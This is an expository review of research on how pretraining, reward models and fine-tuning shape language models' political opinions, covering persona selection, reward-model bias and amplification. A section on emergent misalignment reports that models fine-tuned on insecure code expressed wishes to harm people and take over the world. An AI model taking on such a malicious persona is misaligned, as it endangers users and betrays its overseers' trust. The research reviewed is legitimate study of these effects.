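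Another difficulty is that the political positions in the pretraining datasets are very similar. The scores of RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. If Falcon's answers correlate at 0.88 with RefinedWeb, they must correlate at between 0.84 and 0.91 with the Pile, on which Falcon did not train. The test therefore cannot show that a model learned its positions from its own data rather than from something common to English web text. Because the datasets do not overlap, shared documents cannot explain the models' similarity, but the datasets are too similar to test how different political content would affect a model.

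Pythia and its pretraining data lean in opposite directions on immigration. In the Pile, 459 documents support restricting migration and 533 oppose it, a score of −0.07, while Pythia leans slightly toward restriction. Both scores are close to zero, so this hardly refutes the view that pretraining sets the direction, but a slight lean in the data evidently does not guarantee the same lean in the model's answers.

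The figure for the DPO data is especially easy to misread, because a pair in which both responses lean left adds left-leaning text to the dataset without necessarily pushing the model left.

Ceron and colleagues call the link associative and say it does not show that changing the data would shift the model in proportion. Every dataset they examined leaned left, so the study cannot show how an assistant would answer if its base model had learned from right-leaning text before the same post-training.

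A stronger test trains each of several base models on each of several post-training datasets. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses this test to study cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice. If the instruction data cause a bias, different base models trained on the same data should show similar patterns of bias, whereas if pretraining causes it, each base model should keep its own pattern whichever dataset it is trained on.

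### What reward models inherit

The same logic applies to reward models, since developers usually build them from pretrained language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama.

Their method scores every possible one-token answer to a prompt. They give a reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", append each token in the vocabulary in turn, and rank the tokens by reward. This shows which one-token answers the model rewards most and least, without sampling. In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest rewards to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same comparisons.

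To measure the difference more systematically, Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They looked up the ranks of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", concern ties to other people. In the "best" versions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed in the "worst" versions.

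Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger in the Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The researchers then looked for the same difference in the language models that the reward models were built on. They found it in the probabilities that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to the words. They also found it in the pretrained versions, which is the main reason to trace the difference to pretraining.

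They also asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. DPO's implicit reward can answer this, because its log-ratio can compare any two models, even if neither came from the other. The raw log-ratio is misleading for very rare tokens, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½ (*p* + *q*)(log *q* − log *p*),

where *p* is Gemma's probability for a token and *q* is Llama's. Suppose Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.01 and Llama gives it 0.30. The log-ratio is 3.4 and the score is 0.53. A junk token with probabilities of 10<sup>−12</sup> and 10<sup>−8</sup> has a larger log-ratio, 9.2, but its score is practically zero because neither model would ever write it.

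In the comparison of the two small instruction-tuned models, "Freedom" ranked first on this score among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### Training both on the same comparisons

Published reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They used the same comparisons and identical training settings for both. They trained one pair of reward models on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and others on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback dataset.

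With Skywork, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start and narrowed early in training, as scores for agency words such as "choice" rose in Gemma's model and scores for communion words such as "families" rose in Llama's. The rankings settled about a third of the way through, but part of the gap remained. In the runs with different amounts of data, the source made little difference, but more comparisons left a smaller gap. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

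Even after training on 100,000 comparisons, a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both of the others. Another developer's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. But that developer's method deliberately preserved the original model's ability to generate text, and may also have preserved its values.

These experiments are much better evidence of cause than the correlations in Ceron and colleagues' study, because the base model changed while the comparisons stayed the same. But the training started from instruction-tuned models, so the initial gap could come partly from Google's and Meta's own post-training. The pretrained models differ in the same direction, but the runs do not measure how much of the remaining gap comes from pretraining. The runs also used LoRA rather than full fine-tuning, which might need fewer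 comparisons to close the gap.

"Love" and "freedom" are not political positions either. An assistant that values freedom could argue for open borders or for lower taxes, and the researchers tested neither. The result does establish that identical comparisons can produce different rewards, which weakens any explanation of a model's opinions based on its raters alone.

When training uses a separate reward model, the starting model's lean can affect the result through both the reference model's probabilities and the rewards. If the reward model has inherited a preference for pro-immigration answers worth 0.1 points, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of support over opposition by e (about 2.7), on top of any lean the reference model already had. With DPO, the starting model's lean affects the result only through the reference model.

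### Reward models that learned only facts

A reward model may also score one political side higher without being trained on political comparisons. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three published reward models all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. Elle, by contrast, found that open reward models were closest to Southerners and people with less education, and far from very liberal people. The first study scored freely worded statements and Elle scored the answer options of a survey, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that reward models lean left.

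The published models had learned from human preferences, which might contain political judgements. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets: scientific facts, facts about people and things from Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and simple facts written by language models. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on each dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models scored left-leaning statements higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

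The direction of the lean depended on the topic. In the researchers' regression, left-leaning statements scored about 0.23 higher on labour unions and about 0.10 higher on immigration. On taxes, right-leaning statements scored slightly higher, as they did in the published reward models. On the death penalty, right-leaning statements scored 0.15 higher after training on facts, but left-leaning ones scored higher in the published models.

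Political content in the datasets does not fully explain the lean. The researchers found such content in about 2% of the questions about common falsehoods and less than 1% of the other datasets, and the lean remained when they removed it before training.

False statements and right-leaning statements might also share a style, such as using "not" more often. To test this, the researchers trained a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the lean on the dataset of facts written by language models, so style may explain that result. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relation to the Pythia models' lean.

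The remaining explanation is that the model learned a connection between truth and politics in pretraining. All 12 reward models started from Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, where left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by 2.55 to 1. Perhaps Pythia learned to associate scientific writing with left-leaning positions, so that rewarding scientific writing also rewarded those positions. Some left-leaning statements may also fit the facts better, for instance on climate change, though this would not so easily explain a preference about labour unions or taxes. Fulay and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

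The wording of the test statements is another possible cause. One left-leaning statement is that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights and protections as any other citizen. Its counterpart is that marriage should only be between a man and a woman and that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. A reward model could score the first higher for its tone, because it is a mild general principle while the second combines a restriction with a claim about the opposing side. The researchers checked that the statements expressed the intended side, but they acknowledge that the bias of the language model that wrote them could have affected the wording.

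Two extra runs would help distinguish these explanations. If researchers swapped the labels so that falsehoods earned the higher reward, the lean should reverse if it comes from learning truth and stay the same if it comes straight from the base model. Repeating the training on Llama or Gemma would show whether the lean depends on Pythia.

### Measuring how well a model predicts each party

Surveys work poorly on base models, and generated statements can be biased. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, avoided both by measuring how well models predict what politicians actually said or wrote. For a text *t* of *L* tokens, they calculated the perplexity

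PPL(*t*) = 2<sup>−(1/*L*) log₂ *P*(*t*)</sup>,

where *P*(*t*) is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models on party manifestos, debates in national parliaments and speeches in the European Parliament. The table gives the results of Llama 3.1 70B for the European Parliament, with the groups roughly from left to right.

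| Group | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| European United Left/Nordic Green Left | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 21.0 | 24.4 |
| Liberals and Democrats | 20.6 | 23.8 |
| European People's Party | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy | 17.9 | 20.5 |
| Members without a group | 21.7 | 25.2 |

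These differences compound with each token, so a 20-token sentence is about 59 times less likely at a perplexity of 21.7 than at 17.7.

Instruction tuning raised perplexity by roughly 15% for all eight groups and barely changed their order. For the Llama and Qwen models, the correlation between the groups' perplexities in the base and instruct versions was 0.99. Lerner and Yvon take this as a sign that political fairness, by which they mean predicting all parties equally well, comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning hardly affects it.

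However, the results do not show a lean to the left. The centre-right European People's Party does as well as the Socialists, the Greens do badly, and Europe of Freedom and Democracy, near the right end of the table, does almost as well as the two large groups. In manifestos from ten languages, social democratic parties usually had the most predictable texts and nationalist parties the least, but conservative texts were more predictable than those of liberals or the parties of the further left.

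Also, perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, not whether it agrees with it. A party's texts may be easy to predict because they use stock phrases, or because similar speeches were in the pretraining data. A model could predict a nationalist's next sentence accurately and still argue against it when a user asks for its view. Perplexity does matter for some uses, such as translation, where the models tended to do worse on speeches from less predictable parties.

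For the same reason, the correlation of 0.99 is weak evidence that post-training doesn't change opinions. We would first need to know whether perplexity changes when opinions do. Weeber and colleagues' left-trained and right-trained models would make a good test, because their stances differ by design. If perplexity ranked the parties in the same order for both models, it would be failing to detect the kind of change that users see.

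### Changing the pretraining text

The most direct way to test this view is to change a model's pretraining data. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, using two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They assembled six collections of similar size, one each of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and the same three from Reddit. They continued pretraining each model on each collection separately, then measured each resulting model's political position with the Political Compass Test.

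GPT-2 responded to the propositions in free text. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so the researchers gave it the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree".

Training on partisan text generally moved the models toward that text's political leaning. The largest change highlighted in the paper came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the authoritarian side, to −3.03, on the libertarian side. Most other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while news text changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. Training for longer or on more partisan text did not move RoBERTa to the extremes of the scale.

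Feng and colleagues suggest that the shifts may be small because a model's initial lean is hard to change or because too little text was added. The first explanation would support the view that pretraining sets a lasting direction. But many of the shifts are small compared with the noise that Debevc and colleagues found in the test's scores.

A further experiment comes closer to showing that differences in pretraining survive later training. Feng and colleagues trained the left and right versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same examples and settings for each. On hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the first scored 86.2 and the second 86.9. This pattern did not hold for hate speech against men, where the version trained on right-leaning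 news did best and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts did worst.

Later training on identical data therefore did not erase the effect of the earlier text. However, classifying hate speech is a narrow task, and the differences were mostly a point or two. The partisan text also came at the end of pretraining, when it may have had more influence than it would have if scattered among trillions of tokens.

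More recent work has applied this approach to government propaganda. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) summarizes research in which continued pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, also found that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more positively when asked the same question in Chinese rather than English. Pretraining could explain this difference, but the companies' post-training data may also differ by language, and outside researchers cannot hold those data constant.

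## The view that training selects a character

A base model can imitate many kinds of speaker. On the persona selection view, post-training makes one of them the default, and the model adopts that speaker's opinions as a set. An assistant might then express support for immigration because the people it learned to write like usually do, even if no post-training example mentioned immigration.

### From many speakers to one

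Marks and colleagues named this account in 2026, though they credit the idea to earlier writers. Their argument has four premises:

1. Predicting text well requires a model of the people in it.
2. In a conversation with an AI assistant, the base model treats the assistant as one more character.
3. Post-training refines this character's personality, preferences and beliefs. The model still works by predicting what the character would write.
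4. Each training example is evidence about the character. If an example pairs prompt *x* with response *y*, training makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would answer *x* with *y*.

The third premise is open to dispute, since reinforcement learning can teach a network to play superhuman chess without human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues reply that post-training consists almost entirely of conversations that a helpful person could have written. Adapting an existing character is a simple way to fit such data, and training tends to reuse what a network already has. They also cite research that found an internal direction linked to the assistant's identity, which also exists in the base models and seems to represent helpful professionals there. But they acknowledge that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make such evidence look stronger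 than it is.

In its strictest form, the fourth premise treats training as Bayesian updating over kinds of speaker *c*:

P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*c*) P(*y* | *x*, *c*).

Suppose a base model divides its answers evenly between two kinds of speaker. The first supports immigration 80% of the time and the second 30%, so the model supports it 55% of the time. The model is then trained on five answers about music, each of which the second speaker is twice as likely to give as the first. The odds of the second speaker rise from 1:1 to 32:1, and the model's support for immigration falls to about 32%. Training on answers that both speakers are equally likely to give would not change these odds.

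Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin toss decides whether the assistant solves a dice problem or plans to poison a city's water supply. The coin landed on the side for the dice problem 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, its base model typically gave the two sides about equal chances. Post-training had therefore changed how the model writes the user's lines as well as the assistant's.

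If training selects a character, data that mention no political issue should still shift a model's political answers toward the views of the speaker they imply. This can be tested by training copies of the same model on two datasets that imply speakers with opposite politics. The copies' answers should move in opposite directions.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of narrow data with broad effects is emergent misalignment. As Marks and colleagues describe it, researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and the models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world. On the persona selection view, this happens because a malicious person is more likely than a competent and honest one to put security holes into someone's code unasked, so training on such code favors a malicious character. In a milder case, a model trained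 to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

Changing the prompt can prevent the effect, a method researchers call inoculation prompting. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same responses no longer makes the model broadly misaligned, so the responses alone can't explain the difference. In the formula, an honest speaker and a malicious one would both write the requested code, so the example favours neither.

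Marks and colleagues also describe a study of GPT-4o that found an internal feature more active in misaligned versions of the model. Strengthening the feature increased the misaligned behaviour, and weakening it had the opposite effect. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. This is fairly direct evidence that training drew on an existing type of character, at least for malice. But a taste for country music reveals much less about a person than sabotage does, so training a model to express that taste might not change its political opinions in the same way.

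### Fans of coastal and Southern teams

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) tested the prediction on very simple data. Each training example is a question about the model's favourite sports team, with a team's name as the answer. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 98 answers naming teams from coastal states, and another on 99 naming teams from the American South. He expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative.

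Terry registered nine questions in advance, on subjects such as abortion, immigration and climate change, and had each model rate its support or concern from 0 to 9. The starting model put over 95% of its probability on a single rating for eight of the nine. Both fine-tuned copies spread their ratings more widely, and on some questions the centre of the ratings moved by several points. But the two copies mostly moved in the same direction. Both became more supportive of the constitutional right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, yet both supported abortion. Both often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, while the starting model had rated it at 5.

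When Terry asked the copies to explain their most unusual ratings, some defended them, some said they had meant another number, and some wrote nonsense about anxiety and taco ingredients. The starting model almost always justified its ratings clearly. Terry suggests two explanations that don't assume training selects a character. The starting model normally denies having opinions, and the examples may have taught it to express them. Or training may have made the copies less coherent, so that the wider spread of ratings is mostly noise.

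The hypothesis failed, but the data contained little that could select a persona. Nobody has 98 favourite teams, so neither list describes one fan, and every region has supporters of both parties. Terry also trained only one copy on each list and had no control, such as a copy trained on favourite colours. The result still counts against the idea that any cultural cue brings a full set of opinions with it. So does the finding that neutral PRISM pairs from one country did not pass on that country's opinions.

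### Neutral text in Donald Trump's style

A distinctive style may identify a speaker better than a list of teams. In an informal experiment, a researcher took 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini also rated the political content of the rewritten excerpts, labelling almost all of them neutral and more of the rest left-leaning than right-leaning.

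After supervised fine-tuning on these excerpts, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the Political Compass Test. The shift was smaller but still present when half the training text was in Wallace's original words.

The direction of the result fits the implied speaker, and political content probably didn't cause it. But few people have a style as recognizable as Trump's, so the result may not extend to ordinary differences in tone. Running the test ten times on each model reduces sampling noise, but not the effects of wording and answer format that Debevc and colleagues found. The training text also came from another language model, which may have passed on its own traits.

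### Economics, music and workplace advice

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) ran a larger test using pairs of datasets with opposite slants. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on 50 to 200 examples each. In the main pair, both datasets contain answers to the same 200 economics questions in dry academic prose, one from a free-market position and the other from the left. Another pair covers practical business and finance. A further dataset contains workplace advice in the voice of a human resources consultant, who tends to attribute individual complaints to the structure of the organization.

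For the evaluation, Graham and colleagues wrote roughly 500 prompts on subjects ranging from criminal justice to technology habits. A judge model scored the political lean of each answer. The table shows the average shift from the original GPT-4.1 on ideological topics outside the training data. Positive numbers are shifts to the left.

| Training data | Examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
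| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning business and finance | 62 | +0.13 |
| Right-leaning business and finance | 62 | −0.14 |
| Workplace advice | 50 | +0.15 |

Opposite datasets moved the model in opposite directions, as persona selection predicts. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. However, economic policy is political, so the results from the main pair of datasets mostly show that partisan training on one issue spreads to others.

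The music datasets are closer to the prediction. The speaker prefers country music in one and pop, indie and hip-hop in another. Copies of the model trained on these datasets also shifted politically on unrelated topics, to the right for country music and to the left for the other. On eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", the country-music copy gave extreme answers in 51% of samples and the free-market economics copy in 28%, while the original model gave none. However, the researchers had written the country-music answers to suggest a conservative, working-class American, so the dataset contained deliberate clues to the speaker's politics.

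A third music dataset had no such obvious partisan slant. Its speaker is a snobbish admirer of classical music, and the researchers expected a shift to the right. The trained copy moved right overall and wrote dismissively about transgender people, but it moved left on the environment. Graham and colleagues think the model had taken on the character of a music professor, whose views don't all belong to one political side. They conclude that the models seem to adopt specific personas instead of becoming purely right-wing, but they don't yet know how this happens.

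The mixed profile is evidence against the simpler idea that training only moves a model along a left-right scale, which should have shifted its opinions in the same direction on every topic. But Graham and colleagues identified the professor after reading the answers, and it is easy to imagine a character for almost any mix of opinions. The explanation would be more convincing if they had first written down such a professor's likely opinion on each topic.

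Placing five training examples in the original model's prompt reproduced most of the shift from fine-tuning on economics questions, but much less of it on other topics. This might mean that fine-tuning does more than identify a speaker. It could also be because five examples give less evidence about a speaker than the 200 used in fine-tuning, each seen four times.

The shifts were smaller in other setups. On OpinionQA, a score of partisan lean went from 0.05 to 0.07 after left-leaning training and to 0.01 after right-leaning training. On the main evaluation, Gemma 3 12B shifted by +0.09 and −0.04 respectively. When the researchers mixed the economics data with an equal amount of general assistant data, the left-leaning copy of GPT-4.1 kept about half its shift, while the right-leaning copy remained significantly shifted in only two of ten categories. In ordinary post-training, such economics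 examples would be a far smaller share of the data.

### Side effects of training one value

If a model learns a whole character, training it to express one value should lead it to express others too. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, studied this with 15 values, including honesty, justice, creativity and deception. They took pairs from four existing preference datasets in which only one response expressed a given value, and labelled that response as the chosen one even if the dataset had rejected it. They used DPO to train a separate version of each of eight open models for each value. The trained models then wrote answers on 212 political issues, and another model listed the values in those answers.

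Models trained for justice also expressed fairness and equality, and those trained for creativity also expressed innovation. Training for any of the 15 values made models more empathetic and more validating toward users. Models trained for values such as honesty and empathy refused more harmful requests, while those trained for deception or violence refused fewer. Training for creativity reduced refusals the most.

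A just person is usually fair, so the first result fits the view that training selects a character. But a response that expresses justice will often express fairness too, so the data may have taught both values directly. The side effects are harder to explain this way, since most of the pairs did not come from safety training.

A more serious problem is that the tests of side effects compared the original models with models that had both the training and a system prompt asking for the value. For Mistral's instruct model, training alone raised the share of answers expressing the target value from 2.8% to only 4.5% on average, while the prompt alone raised it to 42.9% and the two together to 48.8%. In post-trained models, much of what looks like a side effect of training may therefore come from the prompt. Training had a clearer effect on base models. It raised the share for Mistral's base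 model from 1.6% to 10.5%, while the prompt alone raised it only to 1.9%.

Arora and colleagues also measured values, not stances, and a model can appeal to fairness on either side of the immigration debate.

### Writing the character first

The experiments on economics and music leave researchers to work out the character from the answers. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, instead started with a written description and trained models to match it. They used 11 characters, among them a sarcastic assistant, a loving one, one devoted to the flourishing of humanity, and a malicious one that hides harm in helpful advice. For each, they trained the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B in three steps:

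1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts while following the constitution. The model in training answers the same prompts without it. DPO uses the first answers as chosen responses and the second as rejected ones.
3. The resulting model writes 10,000 texts about its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts adds details that the constitution left out.

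To measure the change, the researchers gave each model two personality traits from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered a real user's message, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had picked. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to rank the traits by how strongly the model preferred them. The average rank correlation between the three models rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving constitution. The models also avoided traits opposed to their character, although the constitutions described only the desired behaviour.

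The three models converged partly because they all learned from the same teacher's answers. Christian and colleagues, by contrast, found that differences between Gemma and Llama persisted after training on identical comparisons, though they studied reward models and tested individual words.

The researchers also tested how easily the characters broke down. They added eight different instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally, then used a classifier to identify the character from the answer. The classifier succeeded more often, on average, with the trained models than with models given their character by a system prompt or by direct changes to their internal activations. In another test, the original model gave an ordinary first answer, and the trained model continued after the user wrote "Tell me more". On a scale where 1 is perfect identification, the classifier scored 0.95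 for Llama after the full training and 0.79 after the DPO step alone. For Qwen, the scores were 0.86 and 0.66.

These results show that post-training can change an assistant's default character, so that it keeps the new character even when prompted to abandon it. They are weaker evidence about which other traits emerge without being trained for. GLM 4.5 Air served as both teacher and judge, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models to evaluate models may introduce circularity. The training also mainly changed the style of the answers. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, poetic and loving versions of Llama all declined, each in its own voice. The researchers did not ask the characters about politics, so it remains unknown whether the loving assistant favours more immigration than the sarcastic one, though anyone could test this because the trained models are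 public.

### Selection or disturbance

Fine-tuning might also disturb a model's answers without selecting a character. Kamal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on film reviews and mathematics moved Political Compass scores about as often as fine-tuning on political texts did. If disturbance is the only effect, copies of a model trained on opposite data should often move in the same direction. Their answers to control questions should also change, and they may become less coherent or less capable. Terry's results fit this description well.

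The economics results of Graham and colleagues mostly reflect the slant of the training data rather than a general effect of further training. The two copies moved in opposite directions, the control questions barely changed, and scores on a test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original. If the two effects simply add up, the average of the two copies' shifts gives a rough estimate of the general effect, and half the difference between the shifts estimates the effect of the slant. For GPT-4.1, the general effect is −0.01 and the effect of the slant is 0.18. For Gemma, they are 0.025 and 0.065.

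Some of their other findings don't fit any plausible character. On two sets of 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-right and hard-left views, the free-market copy became more extreme on both. Its score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on the hard-right prompts and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the hard-left prompts. A free-market economist would rarely have hard-left sympathies, so a simpler explanation is that the model became more willing to follow leading questions.

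The right-trained copies also preferred to turn right at a fork in the road, stir clockwise and choose starboard over port, while the left-trained copies preferred left and anticlockwise. Conservatives are not known to prefer right turns, so the model may have linked the political and physical senses of "right" and "left". It could do this by associating words, without adopting a character.

A similar problem affects a dataset that presents accurate facts about food safety in the tone of a wellness magazine. The judge rated the trained copy's answers as more credulous on many subjects, but the score rose more on the control questions (0.27) than on science (0.21). The copy may have used that tone on every subject, and the judge may have scored the tone instead of the beliefs.

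Even a clean difference between two copies could arise without a character connecting the opinions. The model might have learned that free-market positions and restrictive immigration policies tend to appear in the same texts, and training on one could strengthen the other directly. The two explanations predict different results for speakers whose views cross party lines. Suppose the pretraining text includes a lot of writing by economists who favour both free markets and open borders. Training on a dry academic defence of free markets should then raise the model's support for immigration if the training selects the character of such an economist, and lower that support if the training only strengthens associated right-wing positions.

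### What character an ordinary assistant has

Persona selection could explain why ordinary assistants lean left without any political examples in their training. Developers reward careful, polite and well-informed answers. If the people who write that way in the pretraining text more often lean left, a model trained to write like them would also learn their opinions. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's post-trained models resembled liberal and highly educated Americans, which fits this account.

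But a helpful professional who serves the whole public would more likely stay out of politics and be willing to consider a client's opinions. That character would explain why neutral answers often become more common after post-training, and would partly explain why models adapt to whoever seems to be asking. It would not explain why models lean consistently in one direction when the prompt gives no information about the user.

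When Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in ChatGPT's usual conversational style, keeping the same content and structure, the shifts on other topics became weaker. The familiar style may be evidence that the speaker is still the ordinary assistant, who happens to hold certain views on economics. But answers in that style are also closer to what GPT-4.1 would have written anyway, so training on them may have changed the model less.

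## Data, method and starting point varied in one experiment

Most experiments on how models acquire opinions vary only the data, only the training method or only the starting model. Liu and colleagues varied all three and used the same survey questions throughout. They also used the same political content for every training method, unlike *Value Drifts*.

### Questions, mixtures and training sequences

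The questions come from OpinionQA. Liu and colleagues kept those that have two to five ordered options and that split two groups, with their majority answers on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint.

| Attribute | Group 1 | Group 2 | Questions | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Democrats and leaners | Republicans and leaners | 200 | 2,500 |
| Education | College graduates | High school or less | 156 | 1,950 |
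| Religion | Evangelical Protestants | Everyone else | 104 | 1,300 |

The training data cover only half of the questions for each attribute. For each of those questions, the researchers used a language model to produce 25 reworded versions for training, and kept the original wording for the test.

Each training dataset mixes the two groups' majority answers. The share *p* that comes from group 1 runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 11 datasets per attribute with identical prompts. Suppose most Democrats (group 1) want more immigrants and most Republicans (group 2) want fewer. At *p* = 0.6, SFT uses "more" as the example response 60% of the time. DPO uses "more" as the chosen response and "fewer" as the rejected one in 60% of pairs, and the reverse in the rest. GRPO treats "more" as the correct answer with probability 0.6 each time it uses a prompt.

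The base models are Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Before training, all three picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, so their answers were not evidence of their opinions. The researchers therefore started every training sequence with SFT, which teaches a model to answer with the number of an option. They compared SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, SFT then DPO then GRPO, and SFT then GRPO then DPO. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used an evenly mixed dataset, so the last stage usually started from a model that favoured neither group.

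### Agreement and amplification scores

Let *n*<sub>1</sub> be the number of questions on which the model gives group 1's majority answer, and *n*<sub>2</sub> the number on which it gives group 2's. The agreement score is

Agr(*p*) = *n*<sub>1</sub> / (*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>).

It is 0.5 when the model sides with both groups equally often. The amplification score is the distance by which the model overshoots its training data:

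Amp(*p*) = Agr(*p*) − *p* for *p* > 0.5, and *p* − Agr(*p*) for *p* < 0.5.

After SFT on 60% Democratic answers, Llama had an agreement score of 0.72 on the covered questions, so its amplification score was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. After SFT on 40% Democratic answers, its agreement score was 0.26 and its amplification score was 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14.

The table averages the amplification scores over the three models, the three attributes and the eight mixtures other than 0, 0.5 and 1. A model that always sided with the larger group would score 0.25.

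| Sequence | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| SFT, DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| SFT, GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 |

On covered questions, all five sequences amplified the imbalance on average. Of the 45 combinations of model, attribute and sequence, only one had a negative score. The choice of sequence mattered more than the choice of base model or attribute. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the party experiment with other random seeds, and when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA. For SFT, it held even when the data contained five times as many general-knowledge questions as opinion questions.

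These results support the view that post-training data determine a model's opinions, because the same base model expressed either group's views depending on the data mixture. They also show that the balance of opinion in a dataset does not by itself predict the balance in the model's answers.

### Whether the top answer creates the amplification

Liu and colleagues count only the option the model gives the highest probability, and this rule alone can exaggerate an imbalance. If answers are assigned to rewordings at random, about 85% of the questions in a dataset with 60% Democratic answers will have more Democratic than Republican examples. A model that perfectly learned the share of each answer for every question would score 0.85 under this rule, well above Llama's 0.72. The rule could therefore account for all of the amplification after SFT.

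In an older study of image labelling, *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) trained a model to name the activity in a photograph and the gender of the person doing it. The model's top predictions exaggerated the gender imbalance in the training data by 0.097 on average, while its full probabilities exaggerated it by 0.032. Much of the exaggeration, but not all of it, therefore came from forcing the model to give a single answer.

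Liu and colleagues answer the objection with a second agreement score, which uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the model's probabilities for all options with each group's survey answers. On this score, the amplification was smaller for all five sequences and shrank most for SFT, but it did not disappear.

The second score can also create amplification, which weakens this reply. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans choose the first of two options. A model that exactly reproduces a 60% Democratic dataset gives that option a probability of 60%. Its answers then match the Democrats' perfectly, so the formula gives an agreement of 1 rather than 0.6. This could happen often, because the two parties answer many questions similarly. A more direct measure would compare *p* with the probability that the model gives to group 1's majority answer, relative to group 2's.

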